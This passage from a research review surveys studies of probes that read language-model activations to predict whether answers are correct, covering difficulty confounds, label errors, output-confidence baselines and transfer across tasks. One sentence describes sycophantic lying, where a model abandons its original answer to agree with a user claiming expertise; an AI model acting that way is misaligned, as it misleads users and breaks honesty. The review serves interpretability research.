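The combination was better in every case, but never by more than two points. When Liu, Tang and Tung compared errors, another signal was right in a third to a half of the cases that the activations got wrong. This overstates the room for improvement, because the weaker signals also make errors of their own. On the linked questions without a passage, the other three groups together came within 0.002 of the activations, which suggests that much of the information must be present in more than one group.

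The high AUROCs with a passage are partly due to the makeup of the test set. It pools three collections, and the model answered about 93% of the questions correctly in one, 90% in another and 52% in the third. A probe can therefore score well on the pooled data by detecting which collection a question comes from. Within the three collections, the selected combination had AUROCs of 0.829, 0.954 and 0.874, compared with 0.932 overall.

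Among the weaker signals, output probabilities were the most reliable at correcting the activations without the passage, but attention and the contributions to the residual stream were more reliable with it. The attention signal, however, mostly reflected whether the answer appeared word for word in the passage. When the answer was in the passage but wrong, attention improved the verdict in only 11% of cases on the linked questions and never on Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

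Most of what a probe can learn from the finished answer seems to be available before the model writes it. Liu, Tang and Tung conclude that the signal is concentrated in the answer tokens, because removing these hurt the detector most, but the losses were small. Without a passage, a detector retrained without the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.831 on the linked questions, compared with 0.839 for the full detector, and 0.842 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.874. Nearly all of its remaining input came from the question, apart from some measures of attention from the answer to the question.

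Another method samples ten more answers and measures how much they agree, which takes more computation. On TriviaQA without a passage, it scored 0.921, compared with 0.874 for the selected combination. On Natural Questions with a passage, the two versions that measure agreement in meaning fell to about 0.56. A model misled by its passage can give the same wrong answer every time.

### While the model reasons

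In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can also predict success when a problem needs several written steps. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B solve problems from three mathematics collections step by step. For each model and collection, they selected 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems so that half of the solutions were right and chance accuracy was 50%. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network on the output of BERT, an older language model that received only the text.

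The table shows the accuracy before the first word and after part of the solution.

| Model and problems | BERT, 0% written | Probe, 0% | Probe, 50% | Probe, 90% | Probe, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
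| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 71.4% |

Before the model wrote anything, the probe was more accurate than BERT in all six cases, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so the smallest of these gaps may be due to chance. BERT reached 69% on the olympiad problems, which shows that much of the prediction is possible from the text alone. Those problems come from international contests, forums and books, and probably vary a great deal in difficulty.

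The length limit may also have helped the probe predict failure. Afzal and colleagues stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and Llama's solutions to olympiad problems averaged about 402 tokens, so some must have been cut off before the answer. A probe that recognised problems with long solutions would then predict failure correctly without any information about whether the reasoning was sound.

For Llama on the olympiad problems, the prediction was no more accurate with the solution than without it. Afzal and colleagues considered whether the model had finished its calculation early and could stop. When they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, the models did slightly better than with no reasoning but worse than with all of it, so the later steps still contributed to the answer. Success can be predictable from the start because a problem is easy for the model, even if the model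 hasn't solved it yet.

Predicting which answer a model will give is different from predicting whether that answer is right. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), linear probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the model's final answer, whether right or wrong, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer more than half the time.

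Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tracked the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from step to step as it solved GSM8K problems. The prompt asked the model to begin each step with the word "Step" and to put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the last-layer activation just before each of these points and measured its distance from the previous one.

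| Part of the solution | Average distance, right answers | Average distance, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Activations moved equally far at the start of right and wrong solutions and differed only near the end. Logistic regression probes also predicted correctness better later in the solution. Their AUROC averaged 0.63 across layers when they used the change from step 1 to step 2. It averaged 0.83 when they used the last change and the activation before the answer marker, with 0.87 at the best layer.

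Wrong solutions may have more steps, so Sun and colleagues tested how well the number of steps alone predicts correctness. It gave an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for logit lens measures and 0.85 for the late activations, all averaged over three runs at the best layer. When they resampled the data so that right and wrong solutions had similar lengths, the activations still reached 0.85.

These probes predict best very late, when the model reaches the answer marker. By then the model has usually written the result of its last calculation, so the probe is closer to checking an answer than to anticipating one. The weak early signal on GSM8K is consistent with the failure of the trivia direction there. It conflicts less with the 76% on olympiad problems than it seems to, because GSM8K contains only school problems of a similar kind, so the question itself reveals less about whether the model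 will answer correctly.

Late predictions can still be useful, because there is time to intervene before the model answers. Sun and colleagues first added a prompt to keep working to every solution. With "Wait, let me double check", accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points because the model changed many right answers. They then intervened only where the probe predicted an error, on about 12% of the 1,319 test questions. "Wait" then lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while adding another "Step" marker raised it by 0.9. Of the roughly 160 solutions the probe flagged, 90 were wrong. The extra step corrected 26 of these and made 14 right ones wrong.

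## Do the probes read correctness or something simpler?

A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are right may only be recognising easy questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every easy question a score of 1 and every hard question a score of 0.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
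| Easy questions (score 1) | 90 | 10 |
| Hard questions (score 0) | 30 | 70 |

AUROC compares each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs and the lower score in 30 × 10 = 300. The other 3,000 pairs are ties and count half, so

AUROC = (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81

The trivia probes in *No Answer Needed* reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83, but a probe that detected only question difficulty could score as high. Its AUROC would be only 0.5 among the easy questions or among the hard ones. It could still be used to warn people that a question is hard, but not to decide which of two answers to trust.

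### Two answers to the same question

A within-question test removes this problem. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the probe scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Both answers share the question's difficulty, topic and wording, so these can't separate them. The probe in the example would always give both answers the same score, so its accuracy would be 50%.

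The test works only for probes that read text the model has written. At the last prompt token, the activation is the same for every answer sampled from that prompt, so the trivia probes and the programming probe on LiveCodeBench would score exactly 50% however good they were. Ribeiro and Devanbu could compare programs for the same task because their probe read the finished code.

A probe that reads only the prompt needs a different control, such as a baseline that already includes difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of question, with accuracies of 62%, 33% and 20%. Once the baseline included the category, activations improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by only 2.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.0 points within one category and −2.5 within another. Results varied by three to six points between test folds,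 so all of these differences could be noise.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's correctness on a question from its own activations and, as a control, from a different model's activations for the same question. On standard evaluations, probes on the model's own activations did no better. The researchers suspect this is because models mostly get the same questions right. If so, a probe on either model can learn nearly the same labels, and only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can reveal private knowledge.

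*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) combines a difficulty baseline with a within-question test. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gives facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and a text detector excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

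On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence (the probabilities of the tokens the model had written). But the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof gave 0.686 by themselves. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions, fixed the analysis in advance, and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including which answer was right:

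| Input to the predictor | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding activations to a baseline of token confidence improved prediction by 0.153, but by only 0.053 when the baseline also included the question features (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109). The smaller gain was sensitive to how the questions were split. Its interval excluded zero in only 16 of 31 random ways of breaking ties.

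The result was clearer when comparing answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe therefore can't be reading only question difficulty.

Answers to the same question can still differ in simple ways, such as how soon they reach a conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs from the second set, the wrong answer did so first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the rest, so it may mostly detect how quickly the model moves toward a conclusion. A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the 73 held-out pairs, which suggests that much of the signal is in the text itself.

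The result also needs replication. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on a second version of Ouro. Both intervals include chance but reach 61% and 67%, so Kirin is fair to call these tests unresolved.

### What the visible answer gives away

The visible text can be an even stronger baseline once the answer is finished. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a list of premises. They compared probes with ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When two language-model judges labeled the answers, the ten features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. With a more lenient definition of correctness, the figures were 0.970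 and 0.837. Adding the activations to the features didn't help. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, and these failures are visible in the text.

Before the model answered, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better under transfer than every activation probe. Villuri and colleagues therefore found simpler predictors that compete with probes at both points where researchers usually probe.

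The labels can create a signal too. An earlier set of labels counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. With these labels, the features and the probe performed about equally well (0.870 and 0.856 under transfer). But keyword overlap partly depends on how long and complete an answer is, so any activation that reflects length will seem to predict correctness. When judges replaced the keyword rule, the strict rate of correct answers fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so the rule must have wrongly accepted at least 65% of the answers it counted as correct. The false signal also persisted under transfer, because the test labels came from the same rule.

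Kirin found related mistakes in earlier versions of the looped-model study. On GSM8K, only 60.6% of answers counted as right when the model had to stop after 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could read were right. Many of the "errors" were therefore solutions cut off by the token limit, a problem that may also affect Afzal and colleagues' olympiad results.

Another of Kirin's tests cut the text at the final-answer line, but 56% of the readable answers to one set of logic questions stated the right conclusion before that line. A probe given the text up to the cut could therefore check a stated conclusion instead of predicting a future one. On GSM8K, the cut sometimes came where the correct number first appeared, so the length of the text depended on the label.

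### What the output already contains

Activations would be more interesting if they revealed something that the model's output probabilities did not. Villuri and colleagues tested this using questions with one-word answers. Each prompt gave the premises of a proof and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. They trained the probe on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until they had tested it on every structure.

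Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The researchers compared its activations with a quantity that requires no probe:

margin = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

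The margin can rank conclusions well even if the model always answers "yes". Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have 3 and 2. Every margin is positive, so the answer is always "yes", but the ranking is perfect. Subtracting 3.5 from each margin would make all four answers right. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting one constant, fitted on other proof structures, raised the model's accuracy to 81.0%. The 8B model instead failed to include either "yes" or "no" in 113 of its written answers.

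The probe still scored higher at every size, by 0.076 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the others. A probe correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged. These probes predict whether the conclusion is valid, which is closer to option correctness than to answer correctness. The two coincide for the smallest model because it always answers yes, so it is right exactly when the conclusion is valid.

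Some of the signal came from the conclusion alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe on the smallest model still had an AUROC of 0.817, down from 0.962. A negated conclusion can sound less plausible even without the premises. False conclusions that swap who does what, as in "the auditor informed the manager" and "the manager informed the auditor", avoid this problem. On these, removing the premises lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so most of its success there depended on the premises.

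A second task removed plausibility as a cue. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and gave a possible final position. The false positions were true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone was no guide to correctness. With two or three moves, the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin. With four to six moves, these fell to 0.581 and 0.538, probably because the model could no longer follow the path. The short-path results are good evidence that a probe can sometimes find information that is mostly missing from the output.

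Changing the labels can also reverse the output signal. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one ordering. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, which adding a constant cannot correct. The model failed to bind the letters to their assigned meanings. A probe would look much better than this baseline even if the same information were available from the output in another format.

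Other comparisons also find that much of a probe's signal is confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal across 14 models. The remaining signal depended on the model's architecture and training, and predictors that used only the output couldn't recover it.

On multiple-choice questions, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a combination of several output measures. This raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. On a second task, detecting identifiers that don't exist in a fixed knowledge base, activations alone worked better than on multiple-choice questions, but adding them raised AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. For Qwen, the identity of the identifier gave an AUROC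 of 0.983, which left little to improve. A probe's high AUROC when used alone is therefore weak evidence of how much it adds.

### Which output baseline?

The choice of output baseline can reverse a paper's conclusion. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that, in five models, activations identified right options far better than the models' own probabilities did. They put each option in a separate prompt and took the activation at its last token, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Using only 50 questions, they computed the direction from the mean activation of wrong options to that of right options, then chose the option whose activation lay furthest along it.

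On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the direction was 9.7 to 32.0 points more accurate than the models' probabilities. But the comparison used the cloze format, in which models often do much worse on science questions than when they answer by letter. The next table adds the by-letter accuracy that Park and colleagues measured for two of the same models, though they may have used different prompts and a different selection of questions.

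| Model on ARC-Challenge | Cloze | Direction | Letters (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 46% | 59% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 48% | 80% | 91% |

A new version of the paper appeared in October 2026 as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. It covers 12 models and includes baselines that use letters. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons, but it did worse than the best letter baseline in all 36. The original gains therefore came mostly from comparing activations with a poor way of asking the question.

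In the first version, the direction reached about 80% on TruthfulQA for the same two models, while Park and colleagues measured 57% and 59% with letters. A weak baseline may not explain all of that gap, but the direction came from 50 TruthfulQA questions and could have picked up how true answers in that collection are usually worded.

Armstrong and colleagues also changed their conclusion about how similar the probe directions are. In the first version, the cosine similarities between the directions for ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were at most 0.31, and mostly below 0.17. They inferred that models represent several nearly independent kinds of correctness. In the new version, they report that the directions for knowledge questions are similar, and that only the TruthfulQA direction is nearly orthogonal to the others.

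Noise probably made the first directions look more different than they were. Let m be the average difference over N questions, D the number of dimensions and σ the typical standard deviation in each dimension. Random variation adds about Dσ²/N to the squared length of m. Two estimates of exactly the same direction, from separate sets of N questions, should then have a cosine of about

1 − Dσ² / (N · |m|²)

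For Llama-3.2-1B, D is 2,048 and the first version gives |m|/σ as 8.1 on ARC-Challenge. With 50 questions, the expected cosine is 1 − 2,048 / (50 × 65.6) = 0.38, compared with about 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. So even identical directions would have looked quite different, but noise of this size doesn't explain cosines close to zero.

The first version's other results concern selection among given options or new formats. The direction separated right from wrong single options with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for cloze probabilities. These figures measure whether a given option was correct, since the models had not answered anything. The ARC-Challenge direction did 5 to 20 points better than cloze scoring on MMLU biology but 11 to 27 points worse on HellaSwag. When it was used to choose among five answers a model had written to trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

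### Accuracy or consistency?

Even a predictor trained directly on correctness may learn to track confidence instead. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model learned to predict, before answering, how much probability it would give the right option. The training adjusted a linear probe at the end of the network and a small set of weights added inside it.

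They then compared the predictions with the model's accuracy and with its consistency, which depends on how concentrated its answers are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options. Suppose that in the mammal question, the model gives the shark a probability of 0.97 and each of the other animals 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01 because the correct answer is the dolphin. A probe that reads consistency would classify this wrong answer as correct.

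| Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medicine, the model often gave high scores to questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the chance level of 25%. On arithmetic, the predictions followed accuracy because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by 0.14 on average. Predictions for individual test questions also moved closer to consistency the further those questions were from the training questions.

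Yax and colleagues suggest that near the training data, the models learn which kinds of question they usually get right, as an outside observer could. That would be another form of the difficulty confound. Away from that data, the researchers suggest, the models rely on how consistent their own answers are. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy, so it was not just reproducing the final output probabilities.

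The training changed the models, so the result applies only indirectly to probes on unmodified activations. Consistency can also still be useful. After training, predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out topics, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words. But consistency misses the errors a model makes confidently, where an internal warning would be most valuable.

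### Does the answer depend on the signal?

A probe could read a genuine signal of truth that has little effect on what the model says. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The outputs of truth probes also moved toward "true" on these statements, so they tracked the model's role instead of the facts.

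If the answer depended on the truth directions, removing them should have brought the model back to its normal answers. For a direction w of length one, removal usually means

h_new = h − (w · h) w

which sets the activation's coordinate along w to zero. Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%. A probe at the position of the answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with what the model said, but accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences.

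Correlation was therefore a poor guide to causal importance. Truth could still influence the answers, because the model could carry the same information along other directions or in a non-linear form, and Ghosh tested only linear probes. The result may also depend on the task, since Wong and colleagues' patches along a single direction did move multiple-choice answers a large part of the way. In Kirin's looped model, adding probe directions to the activations never consistently raised accuracy, but these directions came from older probes, not the one that passed the within-question test.

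### Controls for a convincing study

A study needs several controls to show that activations carry information about correctness that simpler measures lack. The last row of the table applies only to studies that also claim the model uses this information.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | Difficulty, topic and wording of the question |
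| Add question features to the baseline, especially if the probe reads only the prompt | Difficulty |
| Train a probe on another model's activations | Difficulty that most models share |
| Train a classifier on the same visible text | Length, format and timing |
| Compare with output probabilities in the model's best answer format | Confidence that needs no internal access |
| Check the labels and let the model finish | Keyword matching and cut-off answers |
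| Stop reading before the model states an answer, at a point chosen without the labels | Checking a visible answer |
| Keep all answers to a question in the same data split | Recognising questions from training |
| Report confident errors separately | Consistency |
| Remove or exchange the direction and measure the answers | Information the model doesn't use |

The combined predictor must also be able to use the baseline's surface features. An early version of Kirin's analysis compressed 24,576 activation values and a few surface features together, which left the surface features with about 0.01% of the weight. Compressing only the activations fixed this.

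Within-question tests also need many questions, particularly with strong models. It takes about 200 independent pairs to distinguish a true rate of 60% from chance with 80% power. On GSM8K, where Kirin's model was right about 95% of the time, only 93 of 2,000 problems had both a right and a wrong answer. At that rate, finding 200 such problems would take a set of about 4,300.

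## Do the signals carry over to other tasks, formats and models?

A probe that passes all of these controls may still work only on questions like those in its training data. Claims that a probe "generalises" can mean that it works on new questions, a new task, a new format or a new model, and tests on a new model come in two forms:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | Train on trivia questions, test on other trivia questions |
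| Task | Train on trivia, test on arithmetic |
| Format | Train on questions with lettered options, test on the same questions with open answers |
| Model, with a fresh probe | Train one probe in Llama and another in Qwen, then compare how well they do |
| Model, with the same probe | Train a probe in Llama, then use it in Qwen |

A signal that predicts correctness on new questions may still fail on a new task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction learned from trivia questions failed on school mathematics problems. If probes trained separately on Llama and Qwen activations both work, both models have a decodable signal, but the two signals may have little in common. Testing whether they are alike requires applying a probe trained on one model to the other.

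### The angle between two probes

Suppose the direction of one linear probe, w_A, separates right from wrong answers to trivia questions, and that of another, w_B, does the same for biology questions. If activations vary equally in every direction, the correlation between the two probes' scores is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = w_A · w_B / (|w_A| |w_B|)

At 90° the correlation is zero, so a high score on one probe tells us nothing about the score on the other. At smaller angles, the trivia probe keeps some of its value for biology. Suppose right and wrong biology answers differ only along w_B, where their scores form two bell curves with means d standard deviations apart. Along w_A the means are only d · cos θ apart, and

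AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 at 0°, 0.76 at 60°, 0.60 at 80° and 0.50 at 90°.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even perpendicular probes can partly agree, like those of Park and colleagues. The correlation between the scores is then

r = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

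where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Across pairs of data sets in Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The 98% is not very surprising, because if w_B separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of w_B must also do well. The formula also requires w_B, and anyone with enough labelled biology answers to train w_B could test the trivia probe on them directly. The formula therefore helps explain why transfer failed, but it can't predict transfer to a task without labels.

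### From trivia to biology and mathematics

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test on four models from the Mistral and Llama families and ten data sets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense questions. The probes read the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They did well on new questions from the same data set. In Mistral 7B Instruct, their AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best measure based on output probabilities. Using the probes to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question also raised accuracy on all three data sets tested, a gain that the difficulty of the question can't explain.

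The probes usually still had an AUROC above 0.5 on a new task, but they rarely beat the output probabilities. They transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia. Orgad and colleagues counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. They also used labels from each target data set to choose the best token and layer for it. Both choices favored the probes, which makes the weak transfer more convincing.

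In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes on the activation at the end of the model's answer, using seven data sets and three models with at most 8 billion parameters. Probes for three sets of factual questions transferred to one another, but those for biology (BioASQ) and mathematics (GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP) mostly did not transfer.

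Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and in the example above a probe at 60° still had an AUROC of 0.76. Two random directions in about 4,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.013. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found cosines of up to 0.154 between data sets, which is about twelve times that average but still an angle of 81°. Noise in the training data also lowers the cosine, and probably did so for the nearly perpendicular directions in the first version of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*.

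In Azizian and colleagues' data, the cosine accounted for 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on another task. They treat this as the cause of the failures, but a correlation can't establish that, and most of the variation is unexplained. They also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers in the activation. This is weak evidence for separate signals, because when several numbers carry the same information, a probe trained this way keeps one of them almost arbitrarily.

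The activations for different tasks also formed separate clusters, which Azizian and colleagues offer as a likely reason for the failures. A shift between clusters can't lower the AUROC within a task, but it can make the old cut-off useless, as a similar shift did for Ministral 8B on city questions. The researchers trained probes on six tasks and used them on the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% of them on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

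Some probes do transfer to biology questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a probe trained on trivia in Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia and 0.868 on BioASQ. A probe trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.969 on BioASQ but only 0.626 and 0.646 on the two other question sets. It had probably learned something specific to BioASQ as well as a more general signal.

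*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also found lopsided transfer, using probes to predict how a model would verify its own answers. A probe trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.587 on the sentence task, near chance. The correlation r can explain this asymmetry because Σ comes from the new task, whereas the angle between two probes is the same in both directions. If the two probes' outputs rise and fall together on trivia but not on the other task, transfer will work in only one direction.

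Some failures to transfer may come from the question's content. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) removed the part of the answer's activation that aligns with the question, then trained a detector on general questions. On BioASQ, the detector's AUROC was 10 to 21 points higher than that of the strongest probe that used the unmodified activation.

### One shared direction or several?

Ying and colleagues argue that a shared direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly, because training on one task may fail to find it. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes failed almost completely (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims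 expertise. But one probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

They conclude that general and specific directions coexist. As evidence for the specific ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes. These probes still worked on the kind of statement they were trained on, but their accuracy fell toward chance on other kinds.

The evidence for a general direction is weaker, since the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind. Suppose two tasks have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a single probe can work for both tasks even though they share no direction. Azizian and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. The sum of their seven separately trained probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks, and both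 did only slightly worse than a separate probe for each task.

A better test is to train the probe on all tasks but one and evaluate it on the one left out. When Azizian and colleagues did this, the AUROC dropped substantially on every task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that training on several data sets improves results on one left out, but only by 0.3 to 5.2 points for GPT-2 models. More varied training data is therefore worth trying, though it doesn't reliably produce a probe that works on every task.

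It is unclear whether models use the general direction. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along specific directions made the model more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

### Negations and text the model writes itself

Changing the form of a statement can reverse a probe's ranking of true and false statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. This would happen if they measured whether the words fit together, since "Paris is not in France" still links Paris with France. Probes from the middle layers also worked well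 on the negated statements. Researchers therefore can't use accuracy on the training format to choose a layer.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much transfer comes from wording by comparing a classifier trained only on the text of the statements with published truth probes for Llama 2. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the text classifier was 50% accurate on negated translations, while the probes reached 96% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion one, so wording can't explain that transfer. But when the training statements said that one number is larger than another and the test statements said that one is smaller, the text classifier got every one wrong. The probe was 7% accurate in the smaller model and 55% in the larger, so the smaller model's probe had largely learned the same misleading pattern.

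These statements came from researchers, but *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such probes also work on sentences that a model writes. The probes' original training data contained crude falsehoods such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio and colleagues first replaced these with falsehoods that were plausible to the model itself. They then had Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B answer each question ten times, and kept only questions for which about half the answers were right. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. The table gives accuracy at one middle layer per model, with chance at about 50%.

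| Training data → test data | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial → artificial, new topic | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| Artificial → plausible falsehoods | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Artificial → model's answers, SQuAD | 56.2% | 59.2% |
| Artificial → model's answers, TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 49.9% |
| Model's answers → model's answers, trivia | 59.4% | 58.3% |

The probes lost some accuracy on plausible falsehoods and most of their advantage over chance on the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the probes don't generalise well to model-generated text. But even probes trained on models' own answers reached only 58% to 59% accuracy, so the change from artificial text can't fully explain the poor results.

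The choice of questions probably matters more. About half the answers to every question are right, so this is close to a within-question test. An older set of 245 sentences written by OPT, which did not have this balance, gave an AUROC of 0.77 in the same study. Accuracy on that set was 64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5 and 73% with a better one, so the cut-off again accounted for part of the loss. The probes also read the last token of the sentence, whereas Orgad and colleagues got much better results from the tokens that state the answer.

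### What breaks the signal in code

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) varied how they extracted a correctness direction from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe had to pick the one correct program out of four, so chance accuracy is 25%. They used the benchmarks HumanEval, which has short self-contained tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries.

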